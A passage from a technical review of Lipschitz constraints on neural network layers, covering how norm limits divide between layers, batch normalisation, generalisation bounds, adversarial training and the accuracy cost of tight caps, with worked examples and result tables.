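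Norm cannot move from one block's branch to another's, because the skip connection always carries its input forward with a factor of exactly 1. For example, a single block can compute x − 3·ReLU(x) for a single number x. The layers in its branch have norms of 1 and 3, so the block's bound is 1 + 1 × 3 = 4. This function rises until x = 0 and then falls. Two blocks with a branch bound of 1 each also have a combined bound of 2 × 2 = 4, but each block's slope lies between 0 and 2, so neither block's output can fall as its input rises. The same is true of the two blocks in sequence. Although the two designs have equal bounds, the first can therefore compute a function that the second cannot.

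The division between branches also affects the overall bound. Two branches with bounds of 1 and 1 give an overall bound of 2 × 2 = 4, while bounds of 4 and 0.25, which have the same product, give 5 × 1.25 = 6.25.

In their transformers, Newhouse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average that depends on the number of layers N,

((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·F(x).

If F has a Lipschitz constant of k, this block has a bound of 1 + (k − 1)/N. With k = 2 and 20 blocks, each block's bound is 1.05, and their product is about 2.65. With the ordinary sum, the product would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Averaging makes the total bound far less sensitive to the branch norms, but it also fixes how much each branch can contribute.

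Rescaling the input and output is not always enough for residual layers either. Wang and Manchester give an example of a two-dimensional residual layer with a bound of 1.001, whose branch adds a constant to one coordinate and at most 0.1% to the slope of the other. No SLL layer, the residual type with a bound of 1, can reproduce this layer by rescaling its input and output.

### Optimisers and weight decay

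Even when the division between layers doesn't change which functions a network can compute, it affects which of them training finds. Suppose the network w₂·ReLU(w₁x) is trained at x = 1 with gradient steps that increase its output. The gradient for each weight equals the other weight. If both weights are 1, a step size of 0.1 raises them to 1.1, and the output rises from 1 to 1.21. Weights of 4 and 0.25 give the same function before the step, but the same step size changes them to 4.025 and 0.65, and the output rises to 2.62.

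*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves in general that rescaling a unit changes the relative speeds at which its incoming and outgoing weights train. Path-SGD, an optimiser from 2015, avoids this by measuring its steps in a way that rescaling does not affect. Gouk and colleagues note that it outperformed several conventional methods on fully connected networks.

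Weight decay also depends on scale and, like the penalty of Yoshida and Miyato, favours the balanced version of a function. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that, among all the weights with which a ReLU network of n layers can compute a given function, the smallest possible sum of squares is n·P^(2/n), where P is the smallest possible product of the layers' Frobenius norms. If optimisation reached the true minimum, weight decay would therefore act as a penalty on a product, although it is written as a sum.

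The optimiser can also turn weight decay into a cap. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. With weight decay of strength λ, a layer's norm w cannot grow beyond the point where

w = w·(1 − λη) + η,

which is w = 1/λ. A decay strength of 0.5 thus acts as a shared cap of 2. AdamW, a more common optimiser, does not control the spectral norm of its updates, so the same setting guarantees no such cap.

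Newhouse and colleagues compared the two optimisers by training 1,600 small networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 transformers on Shakespeare's text. Under either weight decay or spectral normalisation, Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound. They did not vary the division between layers, but it could matter because a fixed-size update changes layers with different norms by different proportions. If three layers each have norm 2, an update of norm 0.1 is 5% of each layer's norm. If their norms are 8, 1 and 1, it is 1.25% of the first layer's norm and 10% of each of the others.

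### Batch normalisation

After training, batch normalisation normally uses fixed averages for each channel's mean and variance, so it is linear apart from a constant. Its spectral norm is the quantity that Gouk and colleagues cap, the largest ratio of a channel's learned factor γᵢ to its standard deviation:

maxᵢ |γᵢ| / √Varᵢ.

If three channels have factors of 1, 0.5 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 4, the ratios are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the norm is 2.

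Batch normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which undoes a cap on the preceding weights. If projection halves a convolution's weights, the standard deviation of every output channel also halves, the ratio of γᵢ to the standard deviation doubles, and the two layers together compute the same function as before. The limit has to apply to this ratio rather than to γᵢ alone, because a γᵢ of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 still magnifies the signal tenfold. Weight decay is undone in the same way. Gouk and colleagues cite earlier work in which it gave normalised networks no regularisation benefit and only changed their effective learning rate.

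Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that batch normalisation compensated for clipping in a two-layer network for handwritten digits. As they clipped the convolution harder, the norm of the batch-normalisation layer rose, so the norm of the pair fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with every convolution clipped to 1, some pairs still had norms far above 1. Under a 50-step projected-gradient attack, accuracy was 22.2% for the ordinary network and 24.5% for the clipped one. Clipping the convolutions and removing batch normalisation raised it to 41.4% but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. The comparison did not include an unclipped network without batch normalisation, so removing batch normalisation may by itself account for part of the gain.

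Capping the two layers separately is safe but can be much too strict, since one may stretch a channel that the other has shrunk. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore also applied their clipping method to the pair as a whole. The norms of the pairs moved towards 1, although some batch-normalisation layers had norms up to ten times the target. Training went almost as smoothly as with no limit on batch normalisation, whereas separate caps hindered it. Robustness did not improve, however. At ε = 0.02, accuracy under the projected-gradient attack was 25.0% with the pair clipped and 26.0% with separate caps, and separate caps had a clearer advantage under a second attack.

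After training, a designer can multiply batch normalisation's fixed ratios into the preceding weights. A chain of convolutions, batch normalisation and ReLU then becomes a plain ReLU network, so the rescaling proof applies to it again.

### Exponential growth in normalised networks

During training, batch normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the current batch, which changes with the input, so the layer is no longer linear and a fixed ratio does not describe it. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of such a network can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1.

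Their theorem takes a whole batch as input, written as a matrix with a row for each example and a column for each feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal weight matrix and then divides every column by its length. There is no activation function, so only the normalisation can magnify a difference between inputs. They show that for every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights gives a Lipschitz constant of at least C·e^(qm), where C and q are positive and do not depend on m.

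The proof compares two batches that start very close together. The first batch's columns are almost parallel but still linearly independent, while the second has one column that is an exact linear combination of the others. The proof uses weights that make each layer spread the first batch's columns further apart, until they are close to perpendicular. No layer can do this for the second batch, because multiplying by an invertible matrix and rescaling columns never creates a new independent direction. The two outputs therefore end up at least a fixed distance apart. As the network gets deeper, the starting distance required for this shrinks exponentially with m.

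The magnification comes from dividing each column by its length. Practical layers add a small constant δ to the squared length before taking the square root, so a column of length s comes out with length s/√(s² + δ). If δ is 0.0001 and the weights leave the column unchanged, a length of 0.000001 grows to 0.0001 after one layer, 0.01 after two and 0.71 after three. Each layer magnifies a nearly zero column about a hundredfold until it reaches an ordinary size.

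Without the constant, even a single layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it maps a very short column and its negative to opposite unit vectors, however close the two columns were. The theorem's exponential rate is therefore more informative for layers that include the constant, and Soleymani and colleagues state that the same qualitative conclusion holds for those layers.

The proof extends to layers that also subtract the mean, and to ReLU. For ReLU, the construction adds 2 to every normalised entry. The entries lie between −1 and 1, so this makes them all positive and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The next layer's mean subtraction then removes the 2. The growth can also change a prediction. With a suitable linear classifier on top, a change that is exponentially small in the depth gives the wrong label to a batch with a substantial margin.

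This is a worst case. When Soleymani and colleagues measured random pairs of nearby inputs instead of the constructed pair, the magnification hardly changed with depth. They also used trained networks, including a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, to test the prediction that noise does more harm when it adds new independent directions to an image. Pixel noise did lower accuracy more than equally strong noise confined to the image's existing directions. But noise that shifted whole rows or columns was also more harmful, although it added few new directions. These tests support the proposed mechanism only loosely, because they changed the directions in a single image, while the theorem concerns the directions in a batch.

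The product bound remains valid for a classifier whose batch normalisation uses fixed averages after training, as long as the bound includes the batch-normalisation ratios. Fixed ratios cannot account for layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, because it divides each input by that input's own standard deviation even after training. Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation from their transformers so that they could bound every operation.

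## What the division means for generalisation

A network's generalisation gap is its error rate on unseen inputs minus its error rate on the training set. A network that classifies every training image correctly but only 79% of test images has a gap of 21 percentage points. Rescaling a plain ReLU network leaves its output the same for every input, so it cannot change the gap. The division of norms between its layers can therefore affect generalisation only by changing which function training finds. The best-known theoretical bounds on the gap nevertheless contain the norm of every layer.

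### Why the bounds contain the product of the norms

Modern networks can fit even random labels, so generalisation bounds based on how many ways a network could label its training set are uninformative for them. Weight norms are another measure of complexity. If small changes to the weights do not change a network's predictions, training only has to set the weights approximately, which leaves less room for memorising individual examples.

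In their PAC-Bayesian paper, Neyshabur and colleagues add a random matrix Uᵢ to each weight matrix Wᵢ of a d-layer ReLU network without biases. As long as no ‖Uᵢ‖ exceeds ‖Wᵢ‖/d, the output moves by at most

e · B · (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_d‖) · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖),

where e is about 2.718 and B is the greatest length of any input. The product appears because all the other layers magnify a disturbance in one layer. With a small product, the weights can take a lot of noise before the scores move by a quarter of the margin. The PAC-Bayes framework, which bounds the error of randomly disturbed predictors, turns this tolerance into a bound on the gap. Its complexity penalty is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so more tolerance means a smaller penalty.

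### The two bounds

The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples:

test error ≤ L̂(γ) + O(√([B² d² h ln(dh) · Φ + ln(dm/δ)] / (γ² m))).

L̂(γ) is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, h is the largest number of units in any layer, and O hides a constant. The layer norms enter through the spectral complexity,

Φ = (‖W₁‖² · … · ‖W_d‖²) · (‖W₁‖_F²/‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_d‖_F²/‖W_d‖²).

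‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, so each ratio is the sum of a layer's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The ratio is 1 if the layer responds to only one direction and equals the number of singular values if they are all the same.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a similar bound by a different route. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term for the chance of failure, it adds ‖X‖·R/(γm) to L̂(γ), where ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs and

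R = (ρ₁‖W₁‖ · … · ρ_d‖W_d‖) · (Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of layer i's activation, which is 1 for ReLU. The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows, with one row per unit. Mᵢ is a reference matrix, usually zero, chosen before training. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is always at least as good as theirs.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the class of all ReLU networks whose norms multiply to at most r has a capacity at least proportional to r, where capacity measures how well networks in the class can match random signs. Any capacity bound that covers the whole class must therefore grow with the product of the norms, but the lower bound does not depend on how that product is divided among the layers.

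### The bounds before and after rescaling

Suppose three layers have norms of 4, 1 and 0.5, and each has two singular values. Rescaling the layers to equal norms multiplies both singular values in a layer by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Product of norms | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values before | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 18 |
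| Singular values after | 1.26, 0.63 | 1.26, 1.26 | 1.26, 0.63 | 2 | 18 |
| Ratio ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖², before and after | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 | | |

In both cases Φ is 2² × (1.25 + 2 + 1.25) = 18. The same argument applies to R when the reference matrices are zero.

Neyshabur and colleagues equalise the norms at the start of their proof, but only for convenience. They add noise of the same size to every layer, and in the unequal network the layer with norm 0.5 would limit the size of that noise. Without the equalising step, the complexity penalty in this example would be about 5.8 times as large. Since both sets of weights compute the same function, the smaller penalty is valid for both. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, repeat the equalising step and note that it leaves the spectral complexity unchanged.

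The proof can also work without rescaling. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, give each layer noise in proportion to its norm. They get the same Φ for any 1-Lipschitz activation that sends zero to zero, including tanh, for which rescaling changes the function. They require only that each layer's norm be within a factor of M of the geometric mean. Raising M from 4 to 1,000 adds only about 1.6 per layer to the numerator under the square root, which is typically in the millions. Very uneven norms therefore barely affect the bound, even for smooth activations.

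The bounds therefore give no reason to prefer equal limits, such as (2, 2, 2), to unequal ones with the same product, such as (1, 2, 4).

Nonzero reference matrices are an exception. Bartlett and colleagues suggest setting every Mᵢ to the identity for residual networks. With that choice, two layers equal to 2 and 0.5 times the 2×2 identity give a sum factor of about 4.2, while two identity layers give zero. References of 2 and 0.5 times the identity would reverse the result, so the difference comes from the chosen reference rather than from the layers having equal norms.

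How the cap is enforced within a layer matters more than how the limits are divided between layers. With a cap of 1, a layer with singular values of 4, 0.8 and 0.4 has a ratio of squared Frobenius norm to squared spectral norm of 1.05 after projection, 1.8 after spectral clipping and 3 after replacement by an orthogonal layer. At the same margin and the same product of spectral norms, Φ is largest for orthogonal layers.

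Shrinking a layer's norm does not improve these bounds by itself either. Projecting the first layer in the table from norm 4 to 1.26 lowers Φ from 18 to 1.79, but it also shrinks every margin to 0.315 of its former size. The bound depends on Φ/γ², which stays the same. A cap tightens the bound only if training under it produces a function with larger margins relative to its norms.

### Extending the bound to adversarial training

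Networks trained on perturbed images usually have a much larger gap between training and test accuracy under attack than ordinary networks have on clean images. Farnia and colleagues extended the PAC-Bayes bound to this setting for three attacks. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single step of length ε in the direction that raises the loss most steeply. The projected gradient method (PGM) takes several smaller steps. Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM) penalises the squared length of the perturbation instead of using a fixed ε.

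For FGM, B becomes B + ε, and the spectral complexity becomes

{P · [1 + (ε/κ) · P · S]}² · Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²,

where P is the product of all the norms and

S = ‖W₁‖ + ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖ + … + ‖W₁‖·…·‖W_d‖.

The extra terms arise because perturbing the weights also changes the attack. FGM follows the gradient of the loss, whose direction is least stable where the gradient is small, so the theorem assumes that the gradient's norm is at least κ near every input. The partial products in S measure how far the signal at each layer can move, which affects the slopes of the activations. The PGM bound adds a factor that depends on the number and size of the steps. The WRM bound requires the penalty on input perturbations to be large enough that the attack's optimisation problem has a single best solution.

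Unlike P, the sum S depends on how the norms are divided between layers. With norms of 4, 1 and 0.5, S is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. With equal norms of 1.26 it is 4.85, and with norms of 0.5, 1 and 4 it is 3. If ε/κ is 0.1, the squared bracket is 9, 3.9 and 2.6 respectively. By this formula, putting small norms first is best, and equal norms are second best. The theorem covers smooth activations such as tanh and excludes ReLU, so these three divisions can give different functions.

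This dependence turned out to come from the proof. In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) proved a bound for ReLU networks that covers every perturbation up to ε. The bound keeps the original Φ and replaces B with B + ε. If changing the weights moves the margin by at most some amount at every point in a ball around the input, then the worst margin in the ball also moves by at most that amount, even if the worst point changes. The proof therefore does not need to follow the attack. The bound contains no κ or partial products, so rescaling does not change it. The extra terms therefore cannot explain the large gap under attack. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the gap may instead arise because adversarial training produces networks with a larger Φ.

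### Adversarial training with a shared cap

Farnia and colleagues tested their argument in practice on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers), applying Gouk and colleagues' projection formula with the same cap β in every layer. For each of 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, they chose β from four to six values using 500 validation images. For most FGM and PGM runs, ε was 5% of the average length of an image, or about 2.44 on CIFAR-10. This is far larger than the 36/255 common in certification, although the pixel scaling may differ.

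The table gives selected results. Training and test accuracies are measured under the attack used in training, or on clean images for ordinary training.

| Network and dataset | Training | Train / test without cap | Train / test with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 100% / 79% | 100% / 79% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | FGM | 98% / 54% | 93% / 63% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | PGM | 99% / 50% | 92% / 62% |
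| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | WRM | 100% / 61% | 76% / 65% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | PGM | 99% / 49% | 100% / 55% |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | PGM, limit on each pixel | 98% / 48% | 62% / 56% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | PGM | 100% / 78% | 85% / 81% |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | FGM | 97% / 91% | 100% / 96% |

Test accuracy rose in 31 of the 42 combinations and stayed the same in the other 11. Gains were more common with adversarial training (27 of 32 combinations) than with ordinary training (4 of 10). In three of the ordinary-training combinations, performance on the validation images was best with no cap.

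The gap between training and test accuracy can narrow without the network improving. For Inception, the cap narrowed the gap from 50 points to 6, but 36 of those 44 points came from lower training accuracy. The benefit was the eight-point rise in test accuracy. The ResNet result is easier to interpret because test accuracy rose by six points and training accuracy did not fall.

The cap also outperformed other regularisers on AlexNet with PGM training. Validation accuracy was 60% with the cap, 55% with weight decay, 54% with batch normalisation, 52% with dropout and 48% with none of them. However, Farnia and colleagues tuned β but report only one strength for weight decay and dropout.

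Capping the norms of the reshaped kernels instead of the convolutions lowered the figure to 55%. The kernels had norms of 1.6 as intended, but the true norms of the two convolutions were 7.72 and 7.45. The comparison reused the β tuned for the true norms, so a lower β might have made the drop smaller.

These experiments are good evidence that limiting spectral norms can improve generalisation under attack. They don't show that the limit should be the same for every layer, because no run used different limits for different layers.

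### Image classification with a shared cap

Gouk and colleagues used the same projection and measured clean accuracy. VGG19 is a plain chain of convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. A wide residual network adds skip connections and has more channels per layer than usual. All the residual networks in the table used batch normalisation.

| Dataset | Network | Without cap | With Euclidean cap |
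|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 88.39% | 88.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19, batch normalisation | 90.45% | 93.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 95.33% | 95.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 56.14% | 57.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19, batch normalisation | 64.17% | 70.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual network | 78.30% | 78.98% |
| SVHN | VGG-style | 96.95% | 96.59% |
| SVHN | VGG-style, batch normalisation | 96.90% | 98.03% |
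| SVHN | Wide residual network | 97.92% | 97.88% |

The cap helped most in VGG networks with batch normalisation, where it added six points on CIFAR-100. Wide residual networks gained so little on the two CIFAR datasets that chance could account for much of the improvement. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. On ten tabular datasets, the Euclidean cap without other regularisers made no statistically significant difference.

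Batch normalisation also made the layers' Lipschitz constants very uneven. In the VGG network for CIFAR-10, some were more than ten times as large as under other methods, and some were a tenth as large. This does not establish that the cap helped by evening them out, because a cap that cuts the largest norms also lowers their product, and the wide residual networks, which also had batch normalisation, gained little.

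Gouk and colleagues also tried Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, which allows layers to settle at different norms. Networks trained with it were less accurate than those trained with the cap in all eight image comparisons, and the residual network failed to train on SVHN. This is weak evidence for equal limits, because the penalty used the norms of reshaped kernels while the cap used those of the convolutions. Gouk and colleagues call the same limit for all layers a "potentially inappropriate assumption" and suggest that choosing a limit for each layer could improve accuracy further.

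### How far the bounds are from the measured gaps

The bounds are far too large to predict any of these results. For a network with three layers of 512 units, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the constants from the proof of Neyshabur and colleagues give a complexity term of about 184, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. This calculation makes two very favourable assumptions: that B times the product of the norms is only as large as γ, and that every ratio in Φ is at its minimum of 1. Under the same assumptions, reducing the term to 1 would take about 1.7 billion training images.

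The product bound is much looser for real networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the bound for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with the steepest slope they measured at 200,000 images. The bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger, and it was already around 10²⁷ before training. Even the cap of 4 that Gouk and colleagues chose for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 allows a product of about 275 billion over 19 layers.

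A generalisation bound can be much too large and still rank networks correctly, and there is some evidence that these bounds do. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of the layers' spectral norms and the gap between training and test error were both larger with random labels. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed that growth.

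In contrast, the broader comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) found a strong negative correlation between spectral complexity and the generalisation gap, so networks with higher complexity tended to generalise better. The correlation was negative for every type of training setting that was varied. For instance, stronger dropout usually narrows the gap, but the norms grew as dropout increased. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) showed in controlled experiments that the margin divided by spectral complexity could be made to correlate either positively or negatively with test error, and concluded that this quantity alone does not control generalisation.

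In Farnia and colleagues' results, the bound also improved far more than the generalisation gap. On AlexNet with ordinary training, spectral normalisation tightened the bound about a hundredfold, but the gap was 21 points with and without it. With FGM and PGM training, the bound improved by a factor of about 100,000, while the gap fell from 44 to 30 points for FGM and from 49 to 30 for PGM.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, meaning they allow error rates above 100%, and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation. Newer bounds replace the product of spectral norms with more detailed measurements. Yi and colleagues adjust the noise used in the proof according to how strongly each weight affects the output. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the spread of the features inside the trained network, which can make its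 bound exponentially smaller than one based on spectral norms. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks with one hidden layer. It uses a path norm, built from the products of weights along each route from input to output, and accounts for the starting weights. On handwritten digits, this measure stayed well below the alternatives and grew less as the network got wider.

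## What too tight a limit costs in clean accuracy

A tight limit on layer norms can stop a network from fitting its training data, even when the limit seems to allow the function the network has to learn.

### A sine wave under a cap of 1

In the sine test of Gouk and colleagues, networks with a cap of 1 on every layer failed to fit even the slow sine wave, which is itself 1-Lipschitz. The full target was

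sin(x) + cos(19x)/5.

The second term adds a ripple that raises the target's steepest slope to about 4.8. The networks had three weight layers, so a cap of λ on every layer limits the slope to at most λ³. By this bound, a cap of 1.7 allows slopes steep enough for the whole target, while a cap of 1 allows only slopes steep enough for the sine alone.

At somewhat higher caps, the networks fitted the slow wave but not the ripple, and at still higher caps they fitted both. Gouk and colleagues attributed the failure at a cap of 1 to the optimisation, and later work supports this explanation.

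Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, point out that Gouk and colleagues' projection, which scales down the whole matrix after an ordinary gradient step, may not converge to the best matrix within the cap. Suppose that, under a squared-error loss, a layer would fit the data best with singular values of 2 and 1, but the cap is 1. The best allowed values are 1 and 1. But each gradient step pushes the first value above 1, and the division that brings it back also shrinks the second. The second value settles at 0.5, where the gain from each gradient step equals the loss from the division. If the best fit for the first value were 10, the second would settle at 0.1. Li and colleagues say that the method tends to lose expressive power because singular values vanish. In their experience, normalising the weights as part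 of the network's computation worked better than projecting them after each update.

If the hidden units were ReLUs, the cap itself also ruled out a perfect fit, with one hidden layer or two. With every layer's norm at most 1, the slope can reach 1 at some input only if every unit that carries part of the signal is switched on there. The sine has a slope of 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = π. To match both slopes, a network would need all these units on at both points, and they would then be on everywhere in between. But a ReLU network is a straight line wherever its units stay on, so its slope could not change from 1 to −1. The network must therefore be flatter than the sine somewhere, though this argument does not show by how much. Skip connections remove this obstacle. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz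 function over a bounded region.

The sine test is also harsh because the output has to equal a particular number. A classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, so it can do well with a flattened version of the ideal function.

### Limits from 1 to 128 on CIFAR-10

*LiST* provides a direct measurement for classifiers. Its algorithm, Lipschitz Scaling Training, adjusts the limit on the whole network until the network is calibrated, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. After each pass over the training data, the algorithm takes a tenth of the images that it has held back and finds the number T for which dividing all the scores by T gives the most accurate confidences. It then updates the limit:

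L ← L / T.

The limit L tightens when the network is overconfident, which gives a T above 1, and doubles when the network is underconfident with a T of 0.5. The ResNet-18 has 18 orthogonal weight layers along its main path, and the algorithm divides the limit evenly among them by giving each a norm of L^(1/18). On CIFAR-10, starting limits between 0.01 and 10 all led to nearly the same final value, about 34.7, after about 2,200 passes. The algorithm then fixes L and continues training with the held-back images included, which changed accuracy very little.

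For comparison, *LiST* also trained the same network at fixed limits. The table gives averages over three runs. The caps are derived from the even split, and the average confidence from the reported calibration errors.

| Network limit L | Cap per layer | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Certified accuracy, ε = 36/255 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% | 40% |
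| 4 | 1.08 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% | 65% |
| 16 | 1.17 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 82% |
| 32 | 1.21 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% | 88% |
| 128 | 1.31 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% | 94% |

Attacked accuracy is lower than certified accuracy in the first three rows because the attack was allowed a perturbation three and a half times as large.

The network with a limit of L = 1 did worse than the one with L = 4 on all three measures, by 15 points in clean accuracy, 4 in attacked accuracy and 6 in certified accuracy. Repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so chance does not explain this. Too tight a limit can therefore reduce robustness as well as clean accuracy, because an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly. The share of correctly classified images that were certified was higher at L = 1 (89%, compared with 79% at L = 4), but the drop in clean accuracy outweighed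 this gain.

Raising the limit above 4 increased clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Certified accuracy fell almost to zero at L = 128, partly because the certificate requires a margin of about 25.6 at that limit, and training with cross-entropy does very little to widen margins that far. The network still classified about a third of the images correctly under a much larger attack.

All these results come from caps between 1 and 1.31. Raising the cap by 8% added 15 percentage points of clean accuracy, so anyone tuning a shared cap on a network this deep has to search in steps of a few hundredths.

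The calibrated network had 86.6% clean, 43.3% attacked and 34.5% certified accuracy. The certified figure is uncertain because another table in *LiST* gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting. Calibration also does not select the most robust network. When the training loss subtracted 3 from the correct class's score, which forces wider margins, the calibrated network reached 53.0% attacked and 63.1% certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy fell to 76.9%.

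Ordinary training without a limit gave 93.0% clean accuracy and 0.3% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training gave 87.0% and 61.9%. It matched the clean accuracy of the network with a limit of 32 and was 20 points more accurate under attack, but it provided no certificate.

### Why the loss needs large scores

At L = 1, the network was right 63% of the time, but its average confidence was 40%. Béthune and colleagues showed that dividing a network's scores by L leaves every decision unchanged. In a plain chain of orthogonal layers with sorting activations, a cap of 1.08 therefore allows the same decision boundaries as a cap of 1. With skip connections, a higher cap can also give the branches more weight relative to the skips. Most of the difference between L = 1 and L = 4 probably comes from what the loss rewards at each scale.

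A small example shows how this can happen. Twenty images lie on a line: nine of class B at 0, one of class A at 1, one of class B at 2, and nine of class A at 3. A positive score means class A. A 1-Lipschitz function can classify all twenty correctly by zigzagging between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives every image a margin of 0.5. The straight line x − 1.5 is also 1-Lipschitz. It gives the eighteen outer images a margin of 1.5 but misclassifies the two in the middle. The table compares the two functions' total cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−τm)) summed over the images, where m is the margin.

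| | Zigzag | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0 | 2 |
| Total loss with τ = 1 | 9.48 | 5.57 |
| Total loss with τ = 10 | 0.13 | 10.01 |

With τ at 1, the line has the lower loss despite its two errors. No error-free 1-Lipschitz function can have a lower loss than the line, because classifying the middle images correctly keeps the other eighteen margins below 1. Those eighteen images alone then add more than 5.6 to the loss. With τ at 10, the zigzag has a much lower loss than the line. Raising the Lipschitz limit to 10 and leaving τ at 1 has the same effect.

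Béthune and colleagues illustrated the same effect with two classes, each made up of a large cluster with 90% of the points and a small one with 10%. At low τ, the trained network treated the small clusters as noise. As τ approaches zero, the loss becomes approximately log 2 − τm/2, so training maximises the average of the margin m, which is negative for misclassified points. They proved that the resulting classifier can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50% even when the classes do not overlap.

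A low Lipschitz limit acts like a high temperature when the temperature divides the scores instead of multiplying them. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, varied such a temperature t for their smallest network on CIFAR-10, while keeping every layer's norm at or below 1. Their loss subtracts an offset from the correct class's score and then divides all the scores by t. They changed the offset in proportion to t, so it was always about 5.7 after the division. Varying t was therefore equivalent to varying the Lipschitz limit L, with L = 1/t.

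| t | Equivalent L | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 72/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 | Certified, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 64 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/16 | 16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1/4 | 4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

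Clean accuracy ranged from 48.2% to 79.8% with the cap fixed at 1. This is strong evidence that much of the drop in accuracy usually blamed on tight limits on layer norms comes from the scale of the scores in the loss function.

The table also qualifies the *LiST* result, which reports certified accuracy only at 36/255. A network with an equivalent limit of 1 has fewer certified images than one with a limit of 4 at the three smaller perturbation sizes, but more at ε = 1. Whether a limit is too tight therefore depends on the size of the perturbations the network has to withstand. An equivalent limit of 0.25 was too tight by every measure in the table, including certified accuracy at ε = 1.

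The scale has to be right during training, because rescaling the scores afterwards corrects the confidences but changes neither the decisions nor the certified radii. When *LiST* rescaled the scores of a network already trained with a limit of 1, the best multiplier for calibration was about 1.85, whereas the best limit to train with was about 32.

Even a well-chosen scale does not recover all the lost accuracy. Béthune and colleagues trained a small 1-Lipschitz network with a tuned loss, and it reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 validation images. That is close to the 88.6% that *LiST* reports at L = 128, but more than four points below *LiST*'s unconstrained network. The small network had 0.4 million parameters and no skip connections, so its size may account for some of the difference.

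### Signals that shrink from layer to layer

A tight cap can also make signals fade as they pass through the network, because it limits how much each layer can stretch its input but not how much the layer can shrink it. Prach and Lampert explain that gradients shrink in the same way on the way back through the network, so the early layers learn slowly. Li and colleagues call this shrinkage gradient norm attenuation.

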